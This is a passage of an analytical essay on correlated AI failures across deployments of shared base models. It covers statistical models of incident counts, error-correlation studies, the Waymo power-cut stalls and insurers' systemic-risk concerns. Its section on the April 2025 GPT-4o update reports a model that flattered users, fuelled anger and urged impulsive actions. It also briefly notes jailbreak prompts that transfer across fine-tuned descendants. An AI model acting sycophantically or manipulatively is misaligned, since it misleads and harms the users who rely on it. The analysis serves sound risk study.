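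Weak correlations between deployments also have a larger effect when more deployments share a base model. With 100 base models, raising q from 0.5% to 0.6% increases the variance-to-mean ratio only from 0.995 to 1.004. With a single base model, the same change doubles the ratio to almost 2, although the correlation between any two deployments is only 0.001. The ratio can therefore depend heavily on the value of q for real products, which only measurement can determine.

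### What an empty bound leaves open

When the Chen–Stein bound exceeds 1, the argument from many independent deployments no longer gives a reason to expect a Poisson process. The incidents may still form one, or come close. For example, if a cloakroom attendant returns ten coats to ten guests at random, the number of guests who get their own coat back has a mean of 1. Every guest's result depends on everyone else's, so each guest's neighbourhood includes all ten guests, and the Chen–Stein bound is 1.26. But *On a Markov construction of couplings* (Diaconis and Miclo, 2023) cites a classical result that the distance from the Poisson distribution is at most 2^N/(N + 1)! for N guests, which is less than 0.00003 for ten guests.

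Deployments of one base model could also be linked too weakly for the link to matter much. *Poisson limits of sums of point processes and a particle-survivor model* (2007) extends Grigelionis's theorem to certain sums of dependent processes. Suppose each model version gives all 1,000 deployments the same weekly chance of failure, either 0.49% or 0.51% with equal probability, and the deployments fail independently once the version is fixed. If each neighbourhood contains only the deployment itself, b₃ accounts for the shared version. Knowing what happened to the other 999 deployments changes any one deployment's chance of failure by at most 0.01 percentage points, so b₃ is at most 0.1 and the whole bound is about 0.07. A forecaster could reasonably use the Poisson model here, even though every deployment depends on every other. But the forecaster would need evidence that versions differ this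 little, and having many deployments does not provide it.

Weak correlation between pairs of deployments is not enough evidence either. This example adapts a construction from the end of Arratia and colleagues' paper to the 1,000 deployments. Suppose that each week there is a five-in-six chance that exactly six deployments fail, chosen at random, and a one-in-six chance that none do. Each deployment still has a 0.5% chance of failing, and the weekly total has a mean and variance of 5, as a Poisson count would. The correlation between any two deployments is about five in a million. Yet no week has between one and five incidents, whereas a Poisson process would produce such a week 61% of the time.

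## How often deployments of one base model fail together

Whether the Poisson model is safe to use depends on how much one deployment's failure raises the chance of another's. The usual measure is the error correlation, which is the correlation between two systems' failures over the same set of inputs. If both systems fail with probability p, and the second fails with probability q on inputs that defeat the first, the error correlation is

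r = (q − p)/(1 − p)

In the earlier example of a hundred base models with ten deployments each, the Chen–Stein bound stopped being informative when q reached about 10.6%, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.10. Researchers have mostly measured much higher correlations between language models, but they did so by giving the models identical exam questions, programming problems and forecasting tasks. Real deployments seldom receive identical inputs, so these correlations do not carry over directly to incidents.

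### Separately written programs

The precedent is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It tested the safety engineering idea that if several teams separately write programs for the same task, the programs should rarely fail on the same input, and a majority vote among them should be very reliable. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

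Six of the programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the more reliable program failed, the other did too. Despite this overlap, the correlation between their errors from this fault is only about 0.40, because the worse program also failed on many tests that the better one passed.

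Supporters of voting systems attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defends it. Forty years after the experiment, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a similar result for AI systems. Five coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, worked from the original specification. They ran 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 joint failures in a million tests, but there were 429. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

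Using different agents reduced shared failures only slightly. Ron and colleagues found that, among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 65% failed on exactly the same tests when the same agent wrote both, compared with 55% when different agents did. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, the experiment used only one task, and a few tricky geometric conditions account for most of the overlap.

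Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would share 1.2 failures on average by chance. On ordinary tests, the overlap was on average 2.04 standard deviations above chance. It was 0.36 standard deviations higher for pairs from the same model than for pairs from different models, and using the same style of prompt made almost no difference.

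On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the average excess rose to 3.39 standard deviations. Much of this rise may be an artefact of the number of tests, because each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, and the same correlation produces a larger excess when there are more tests. The gap between same-model and different-model pairs also grew, to 0.78, somewhat more than the extra tests would explain. This suggests sharing a model matters most on unusual inputs. Voting among five programs from one model achieved 24% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, compared with 44% when the programs came from at least two models.

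### Copies of one model and models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models and uses multiple-choice exam questions. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford. When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%.

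Two models with the same architecture (network design) agreed 7.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face questions. Coming from the same company added 6.6 points there and 2.2 on HELM. Accuracy had a larger effect than company on HELM, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. Models might therefore become more alike as they improve, even when competitors build them.

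These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong together. Two models can also share an architecture without sharing a base model, because two companies can train the same design on different data. Outsiders may not be able to group deployments by base model, because the relationships between models are not always public. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were directly related.

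*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) directly compared copies of the same model. It tested four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on questions with one correct and one incorrect answer from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. The error correlation averaged 0.68 between runs of the same model, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral, and was 0.40 between different models.

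To show what this means for a group of N copies, Begin and colleagues used a formula from survey sampling for the equivalent number of independent ones:

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A thousand copies are equivalent to only about 1.5, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/r.

The correlation depended heavily on training done after the base model was complete. Preference training teaches a model to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. In the Tulu 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Developers usually do this training before they sell access to a model, so it affects every customer's product.

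Product makers can vary other settings themselves, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. Assigning each copy a different role, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered it only from 0.60 to 0.44. These roles resemble the instructions that a clinic or a shop might give the same base model. The correlations may be lower in ordinary use, because TruthfulQA concentrates on errors that models are likely to have learned from the same human sources.

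On other tasks, error correlations between models from different developers vary widely. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25 among 15 open models that judged the same claims. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations between 0.38 and 0.65 for five models on 500 everyday calculation problems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest values, 0.74 to 0.82, for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecasting 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some of the events had happened before the models' training ended, but removing the questions whose answers the models probably knew left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

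### What changes when developers adapt the model

A company can adapt a base model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the company's own data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of whether adapted models still fail together. The test divided the rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if they failed independently. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people, the expected rate at which all three fail the same person is 0.1%, so an observed rate of 0.5% would give a ratio of 5.

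Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio, but sharing a base model (CLIP for images, RoBERTa for text) gave mixed results that depended on how developers adapted it. Failures coincided more when developers trained only a small classifier on top of the unchanged base model than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Many of today's products add instructions to a model their developers cannot alter, so they are closer to the case with more coincident failures. But CLIP and RoBERTa are much smaller and older than the models behind these products, so the size of the effect may have changed.

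Newer evidence confirms that later training affects where models fail. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined when models abandon an answer because a user pushes back. Models from the same base gave way on different questions if their later training differed. The best predictor of where a finished model would give way was the same model just after its preference training. Another model trained from the same base was a much weaker predictor, and the base model was the weakest. Products from two companies that each fine-tune one base model extensively may therefore share fewer of these failures than products from two companies that use the same finished chat model.

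According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), attack prompts refined against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts refined against unrelated models. Weaknesses pass from a base model to the models fine-tuned from it, but not the other way, so a flaw that one company introduces through fine-tuning stays in that company's product.

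Separate training runs may not remove a shared failure. In their theoretical paper *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish failures caused by random choices within a training run from failures caused by the data. Repeating the training can help with failures caused by random choices. But if the data contain no examples of some rare group, every model trained on them may fail that group. A base model trained on such data can pass the same gap to all its deployments.

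### The dispute over the baseline

All these comparisons need a baseline for how often independent systems would fail together, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. Spiro, for example, calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently choose random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the answers are yes, their errors have a correlation of 0.86, because the same outcome enters both errors. A correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models therefore does not by itself show that the models reason alike. Spiro contrasts it with values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if the human studies defined errors in the same way.

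Question difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each fail 5% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. Suppose also that their failures are independent within each half. Over the whole test, their error correlation is still 0.40, the same as the value for different models on TruthfulQA.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, turned this into a general objection. One of them, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on the study of 349 and 71 models. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

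Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the formula's value into a probability. Fitting θ, d and a, then subtracting the predicted probability from each actual result, left a much smaller correlation than earlier baselines had implied. For some pairs of models, a strongly positive correlation became slightly negative.

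This result would suggest that most of the apparent similarity comes from the questions, but Jo and colleagues also show that the method can hide real similarity. It estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so it is least able to find a blind spot that every model shares, because the questions in it just look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models practically disappeared. It returned as they added models from other companies, whose different answers showed that some of the questions were not hard for every model. The same thing happened with 40 simple prediction programs that guessed whether people earned more than $50,000.

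Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of joint failures, however strongly linked, is consistent with independence given some hidden variable, which need not be question difficulty. Their proof uses the full list of which models fail as the hidden variable. Given that list, each model's chance of failure is either 0 or 1, and events with those probabilities are always independent. For ten models, the variable needs at most 1,024 values, one for each possible list. An analyst can therefore explain away any correlation by allowing enough hidden structure, so a claim of independence means little unless the analyst states what it is conditional on.

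Jo and colleagues see evidence in the Hugging Face data that some of the similarity is real. The models there formed two clusters that matched the models' origins, such as their developers and model families, better than they matched any specialisation by subject. The models in the HELM data were too alike to settle the question.

The theorem is less of an obstacle for incident counts, because the Poisson model conditions only on the rate the forecaster knows, not on flaws the forecaster cannot see. Joint failures caused by difficult questions still count, because when a hard input reaches many products in the same week, they fail together whether the input or the models are to blame. Knight and Leveson took the same view of their programs, arguing that the reason they fail together is unimportant to an operator and "it merely matters that they do." The cause does matter to a company that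 hopes to reduce joint failures by switching base models, since another model may also fail on the same inputs.

### The variance for a thousand deployments

The formula given earlier for the variance of correlated counts comes from adding up variances and covariances. Suppose each of n deployments has an incident in a given week with probability p, and otherwise has none. Each deployment's count then has a variance of p(1 − p). If the incidents in any two deployments have a correlation of r, their covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, is rp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of all n variances and of the covariances for all n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

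np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)rp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Correlation multiplies the variance by the expression in square brackets, which is also the denominator in the formula for the equivalent number of independent copies. If each of 1,000 deployments has a 0.5% chance of an incident in a given week, the mean is 5 incidents a week whatever the correlation.

| Correlation between incidents | Chance of an incident in one deployment, given one in another | Variance compared with independence | Standard deviation |
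|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 time | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 2 times | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 11 times | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 101 times | 22 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 401 times | 45 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 680 times | 58 |

With 1,000 deployments of one base model, even a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance eleven times what it would be if they failed independently. Using many base models may not solve the problem, because the measured correlations between different models are far from zero. The earlier example of 100 base models with ten deployments each assumed that deployments of different base models fail independently. On TruthfulQA, the correlation between different models was about 58% of the correlation between copies of the same model. If the same proportion held for incidents, a correlation of 0.01 within each base model would imply 0.0058 between them, and moving the 1,000 deployments from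 one base model to a hundred would reduce the variance only from eleven to about seven times the independent value.

### Different inputs and different safeguards

The error correlations from shared questions cannot be used directly in this formula. Two identical copies of a model that always make the same mistakes have an error correlation of 1. But if the copies receive unrelated inputs and their failure rate is known, a failure in one does not change the probability that the other will fail that week, so the correlation between their incidents is zero. When the failure rate is known, the correlation between incidents depends on how often the copies receive the same or similar inputs.

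Even a small overlap in inputs can greatly increase the variance of the incident count. Suppose each deployment handles one risky input a week. One common input, perhaps a question about a breaking news story, has a 12% chance of reaching each deployment, and the deployments it doesn't reach receive unrelated inputs. Any two deployments then both receive the common input in about 1.4% of weeks, so the correlation between their incidents is 1.4% of their error correlation. If the error correlation is 0.68, the incident correlation is just under 0.01, and the variance is almost eleven times what it would be if incidents were independent.

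The overlap is much larger in some uses, such as hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable by any standard, so shared error may explain only part of the difference. Attackers can also create overlap on purpose by finding a prompt that breaks one product and trying it on every other product with the same base model.

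Separate safeguards reduce the correlation between incidents. Suppose a model fails on 5% of risky inputs, and each product has its own safeguard that independently stops 90% of these failures. The chance of an incident is again 0.5%, but an error correlation of 0.68 between the models produces a correlation of only 0.065 between incidents on shared inputs. With the 12% chance of a common input, the correlation between incidents falls to about 0.0009. Even then, the variance of the incident count across 1,000 deployments is nearly double what it would be if incidents were independent.

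That calculation assumes that each product's safeguard misses failures independently of the other's. Companies often use a second language model to check the output of the first, and two products may use the same checker. Checkers from different developers can also miss the same errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim about 13% of the time. If two products' safeguards tend to miss the same failures, they still reduce the number of incidents, but they weaken the link between the products' incidents less than independent safeguards would.

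Deployments that share a model version can also fail together when their inputs never overlap. This link hardly mattered in the earlier example, where the version gave every deployment a weekly chance of failing of either 0.49% or 0.51%. If the two equally likely values were 0.1% and 0.9%, the correlation between two deployments would still be only about 0.003, but the variance of the total would be about four times as large as under independence. Tests on shared questions cannot measure this link because they compare fixed versions of the models. To estimate it, researchers would have to follow the same deployments through many updates.

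## One fault behind many incidents

"Correlated failure" can mean two things. A brief fault may hit many deployments at about the same moment, or an update may introduce a flaw that raises the rate of incidents for as long as that model version stays in use. Both make weeks with very many incidents more common than they would be under a Poisson process, but only a lasting flaw makes one week's count useful for forecasting the next week's. A compound Poisson process is the natural model for a brief fault, and a Cox process for a lasting flaw.

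### Faults that strike once

In the earlier example of a compound Poisson process, faults occurred once a week on average, and each caused five incidents at once. If N is the number of faults in a week, the number of incidents is 5N. N has a mean and variance of 1, and multiplying a quantity by 5 multiplies its mean by 5 and its variance by 25. The weekly incident count therefore has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25.

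A week with 15 or more incidents now requires only three faults. The probability is

1 − e^(−1)(1 + 1 + ½) = 8.0%

which is about four weeks a year, compared with one week in 85 years when incidents arrive singly.

Real faults differ in how many incidents they cause, and the large ones account for most of the variance, so the average is not enough to estimate the risk of a very bad week. If faults arrive at a rate of ν a week and each causes B incidents, the weekly count has mean νE[B] and variance νE[B²], where E denotes an average. Suppose one fault arrives a week on average, and 90% of faults cause one incident while 10% cause 41. The average is still five incidents per fault, but the variance of the weekly count is 169, compared with 25 when every fault causes exactly five. The probability of 41 or more incidents in a week rises from about one in 900,000 to 9.5%.

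However many incidents each fault causes, the weekly counts are independent of each other, because each week's count depends only on that week's faults. Even after a week with 15 incidents, the forecast for the next week is still 5.

Batches instead violate the assumption that incidents arrive one at a time or, if the record identifies the deployments, the assumption that deployments are independent. The dependence between deployments can be very hard to see. Suppose each fault hits five of 1,000 deployments, chosen at random. By the thinning theorem, each deployment's own incidents follow an exact Poisson process with a rate of 0.005 a week. The correlation between any two deployments is only 0.004. Yet the variance of the weekly total is 5 × (1 + 999 × 0.004), or about 25, and the correlation accounts for four fifths of it.

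### The San Francisco power cut

A well-documented batch of this kind occurred on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs the city's largest robotaxi service, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests for confirmation came in a concentrated spike. The resulting backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

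According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state commission that regulates robotaxi services, some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and at about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car.

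The size of this batch depends on what one counts. The 1,593 stops include some unrelated to dark signals, such as waits behind other stationary vehicles, so the number caused by the backlog is smaller and unknown. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. It also reports 63 manual retrievals and at least three cars that got in the way of emergency services. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation. Most of the stops were too minor to count as AI incidents, but those three obstructions clearly qualify.

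A database editor might reasonably enter the whole evening as one incident. If editors did this with every batch of failures, the entries would arrive one at a time, and a Poisson model could fit them well. That model would describe how often faults occur. Estimating the number of blocked streets or injured people would still require a model of the size of each batch.

The cars' software followed the same rule about asking for confirmation, which Waymo had adopted in its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The cars also relied on the same remote assistants, so each request lengthened the wait for all the others. If the fleet had used separate teams of assistants, the same rule and power cut would have produced smaller and less closely linked groups of stops.

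The case departs from the compound Poisson model partly because the stops were spread over hours and were not strictly simultaneous. This hardly affects weekly counts. In the example with one fault a week, scattering each fault's five incidents at random over the following 24 hours produces a correlation of only 0.02 between neighbouring weeks. The correlation between neighbouring days would be 0.18, so an analyst with daily counts could not ignore the spread.

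Waymo's response departs further from a compound Poisson process with a constant fault rate, in which one batch doesn't affect the chance or size of later ones. The company now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. If these changes work, the next power cut will cause a smaller batch or none, so a large batch makes another like it less likely.

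### Flaws that last as long as the version

Now suppose that incidents arrive one at a time, but each new model version has a rate of either 2 or 8 incidents a week, with equal probability, and keeps that rate until the next update. This is a Cox process. The expected count for a week is again 5 when the version's rate is unknown.

The variance of a weekly count is the average rate, 5, plus the variance of the rate. Both possible rates lie 3 away from the average, so the variance of the rate is 9 and the total is 14.

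Two weeks under the same version have the same rate but are otherwise independent, so the covariance between their counts is the variance of the rate, 9. The correlation is 9/14, or 0.64. Weeks on opposite sides of an update have zero correlation because the new version has an independently drawn rate.

A forecaster can use this correlation. By Bayes's rule, a week with k incidents multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 4^k × e^(−6). After a week with eight incidents, the odds are about 162 to 1, the probability of the higher rate is 99.4%, and the forecast for the next week is about 8.0. After a week with two, the probability is 3.8% and the forecast is about 2.2. If increments were independent, both forecasts would stay at 5. Even a week with the average of five incidents raises the forecast to 6.3, because five incidents are more likely at a rate of 8 than at a rate of 2.

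These forecasts assume the version stays in place. If there is a 1 in 13 chance of an update before the next week begins, the forecast after a week with eight incidents falls slightly, to 7.7. If the update is certain to arrive before that week, the forecast returns to 5.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

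OpenAI attributes the change to training. Developers reward a model during training for replies that score well on several measures, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the new measure and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The tendency was part of the model, not the result of an event at a particular moment, and it was present in every conversation that used the new version.

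The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published no count of harmful conversations, so its account supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of the size of the effect. It does give good reason to think that the rate changed while the version was in use. The rate would have climbed as the rollout reached more users, dropped after the change to the instructions, and returned to its old level during the rollback. The update also cannot explain every incident of this type. For example, GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a California man's delusions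 in March, a month before the update. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, so it is evidence that many users were exposed to the same flaw, but not that the flaw spread to other companies' products.

The episode lasted about five days, so how it looks in a record depends on the length of the counting period. In daily counts, it would appear as a run of bad days, each helping to predict the next. In monthly counts, it would fall entirely within April and look like a batch.

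### Why the length of the period matters

The table compares the two examples with an ordinary Poisson process. In the last row, a single model version is in use for all 13 weeks.

| | Poisson process | Five incidents per fault | Rate of 2 or 8, set by version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per week | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Variance per week | 5 | 25 | 14 |
| Correlation between weeks of one version | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
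| Chance of a week with no incidents | 0.7% | 37% | 6.8% |
| Chance of 15 or more in a week | 0.02% | 8.0% | 0.9% |
| Chance of 100 or more in 13 weeks | 0.003% | 4.3% | 33% |

Batches are more likely than lasting flaws to produce a terrible week, but less likely to produce a terrible quarter. With batches of five, reaching 100 incidents in 13 weeks takes at least 20 faults when 13 are expected, and weeks with many faults tend to be offset by weeks with few. A bad version raises the rate every week. At 8 incidents a week it averages 104 over the quarter, so about two thirds of bad versions reach 100. Batches therefore matter more to a hospital that must have enough staff for its worst week, while lasting flaws matter more to a regulator budgeting for next quarter's investigations.

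The same contrast suggests a way to tell the two apart in a long record. With batches of five, the variance-to-mean ratio is 5 for periods of any length, whether an hour or a year. With lasting flaws, the ratio for a period of t weeks within one version is

1 + 1.8t

This gives a ratio of 1.3 for a day, 2.8 for a week and 24.4 for 13 weeks. The ratio stops growing once the periods become much longer than the life of a version. An analyst who uses only one period length cannot tell the two mechanisms apart, because a suitable batch size will reproduce any single ratio above 1.

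Both mechanisms can operate together. Suppose every fault causes five incidents, and a version has either 0.4 or 1.6 faults a week, with equal probability. The average number of incidents a week is again 2 or 8, depending on the version, but the variance of the weekly count rises to 34 and the correlation between weeks falls from 0.64 to 0.26. The versions differ as much as before, but the batches add noise that makes the difference harder to see in weekly counts. A weak correlation between weeks is therefore poor evidence that all versions are equally safe.

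### Conditioning on the version

A defender of the Poisson model can reply that the lasting flaw does not invalidate it. In the Cox example, incidents within a given version arrive singly, at a constant rate and independently from week to week. On this view, the analyst should fit a separate Poisson process to each version.

This is correct if each version has a fixed rate, and it is a sensible way to describe a version that has been in use for a long time. But a forecaster has to know the rate, and cannot learn it from the name of a new version. On the day of an update, the forecaster in the example knows which version is running and still faces a variance of 14 for the coming week.

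Tests before release can narrow the range, but the sycophantic update passed them. OpenAI says its automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had full access to the model but released it without a good estimate of how often it would be sycophantic, and outsiders would have known less.

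Once incidents begin to arrive, a forecaster can identify the rate sooner if the possible rates are further apart. If the rate is either 2 or 8 incidents a week, choosing the more likely one is wrong 7.6% of the time after one week and 2.2% after two. If the rate is either 4.5 or 5.5 a week, it takes about 80 weeks to reduce the error to 2%, and by then the developer may well have replaced the version.

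Differences of that size raise the variance of a weekly count only from 5 to 5.25, but if a version stays in use for a year, they raise the variance of the yearly total from 260 to 936. Someone forecasting the yearly total needs the answer sooner than 80 weeks.

The reply also assumes that a version has only one rate. In April 2025, the same version of GPT-4o presumably caused less harm on Monday morning than on Sunday afternoon, because its instructions changed overnight. A version's rate can also change when a large customer adopts it, or when attackers find a prompt that gets past its safeguards. The analyst could condition on the instructions, customers and attackers as well as the version, but a forecaster learns most of these facts only afterwards. Enough conditioning can also make any pattern of failures look independent, as the theorem on hidden variables shows.

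Conditioning on the version also does not remove batches. Even if a version's fault rate is known and constant, incidents still arrive five at a time when each fault hits five deployments.

### What one version's record cannot reveal

Suppose the first version has a rate of 8 incidents a week and stays in use for two years. Its weekly counts will have a mean and variance both near 8, with no correlation between weeks. A statistician who tests them for overdispersion will probably find none and may conclude that incidents form a Poisson process with an unknown but fixed rate.

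The Cox process from the example produces the same kind of record. Its rate was drawn at random once, before the first incident, and the incidents then followed an ordinary Poisson process with a rate of 8. Given a rate of 8, any possible record has the same probability whether that rate was drawn at random or fixed. The record therefore contains no evidence about the value that was not drawn. Similarly, someone who rolls a die once and gets a six can't tell from that roll whether the other faces also have six dots.

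More data from the same version don't help distinguish the two interpretations. Ten years of counts, or counts from a million deployments, would give a very precise estimate of that version's rate but wouldn't show how rates vary between versions. Both interpretations give the same forecasts while that version stays in use. They differ at the next update, when a forecaster who believes in a fixed rate predicts 8 incidents a week and one who knows how versions vary predicts 5.

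Data from several versions can show whether the incident rate differs between them, because each version adds another draw of the rate. Suppose one version has 31 incidents in 13 weeks and its successor has 98 in the next 13. If both had the same rate, the difference between the two totals would have a standard deviation of about 11. The observed difference of 67 is almost six times that, which rules out a common rate.

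The number of versions needed to detect that rates vary depends partly on luck. If each version is equally likely to have a rate of 2 or 8, two versions have a 50% chance of having the same rate, in which case they provide no evidence of variation. The chance that all versions have the same rate is 6% with five versions and 0.8% with eight.

Estimating how much the rates vary takes longer than showing that they do. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch, which gives about six versions. Even if an analyst could measure each version's rate exactly, and the rates followed a normal distribution, a variance estimated from six versions would have a standard error of about 60%. Counting incidents more carefully would not reduce this error, but including comparable models from other developers might.

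A difference in reported incidents between versions also does not prove that the versions caused it, because the number of users may have grown or journalists may have become more interested in the meantime. The best comparison would be with deployments that stayed on the older version during the same weeks. If incidents rose only in the products that had switched, growing press attention would be an unlikely explanation.

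Finally, the rates may follow a trend rather than being random draws. If each version is a little safer than the last, a forecaster should extend the trend instead of forecasting a return to the average. With only a few versions, it is hard to distinguish a trend from a lucky run, so forecasts for the next version should have wide ranges under either assumption.

### What insurers fear

An insurer can promise to pay large claims because few of its customers usually claim at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 0.5% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $5 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of 15 or more is about 0.02%. Suppose instead that all the claims come from one possible fault in a shared model, which has a 0.5% chance of occurring in a year and would hit every customer. The expected payment is still $5 million, but there is a 1 in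 200 chance each year that the insurer owes $1 billion.

Selling more policies makes the independent claims more predictable. With ten times as many customers, the standard deviation of the total falls from 45% of the mean to 14%. For claims from the shared fault, the standard deviation stays at about 14 times the mean, regardless of the number of customers. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes this difficulty, citing an industry report in which dependence on a few models and suppliers undermines the assumption of diversification.

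According to Tom's Hardware, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not a thousand losses at once from an upstream failure. The Decoder gives the number of claims as 1,000 or 10,000. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that Aon repeated the general warning in November 2026, this time about failures at major technology providers.

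Insurers cannot rely on geography to limit such losses, as they can with an earthquake or a flood. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* summarises a white paper in which Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, expects a flaw in a widely used model to cause losses across industries and countries. The insurer Chubb also tells customers that AI may make losses more correlated, partly because errors repeat across transactions.

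The Swiss insurer Zurich comes closest to separating the mechanisms. It says in *How Do We Navigate a Safe AI Transformation* that failures tend to cluster when organisations deploy identical AI systems, and that one compromised model could affect thousands of applications. Its later study with the University of St. Gallen distinguishes concentration from correlation, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). Concentration means that many organisations depend on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure, so a single disruption can hit them all. Correlation, in the study's sense, means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic, even without a common provider. Claims may then emerge across unrelated organisations with no outage to connect them.

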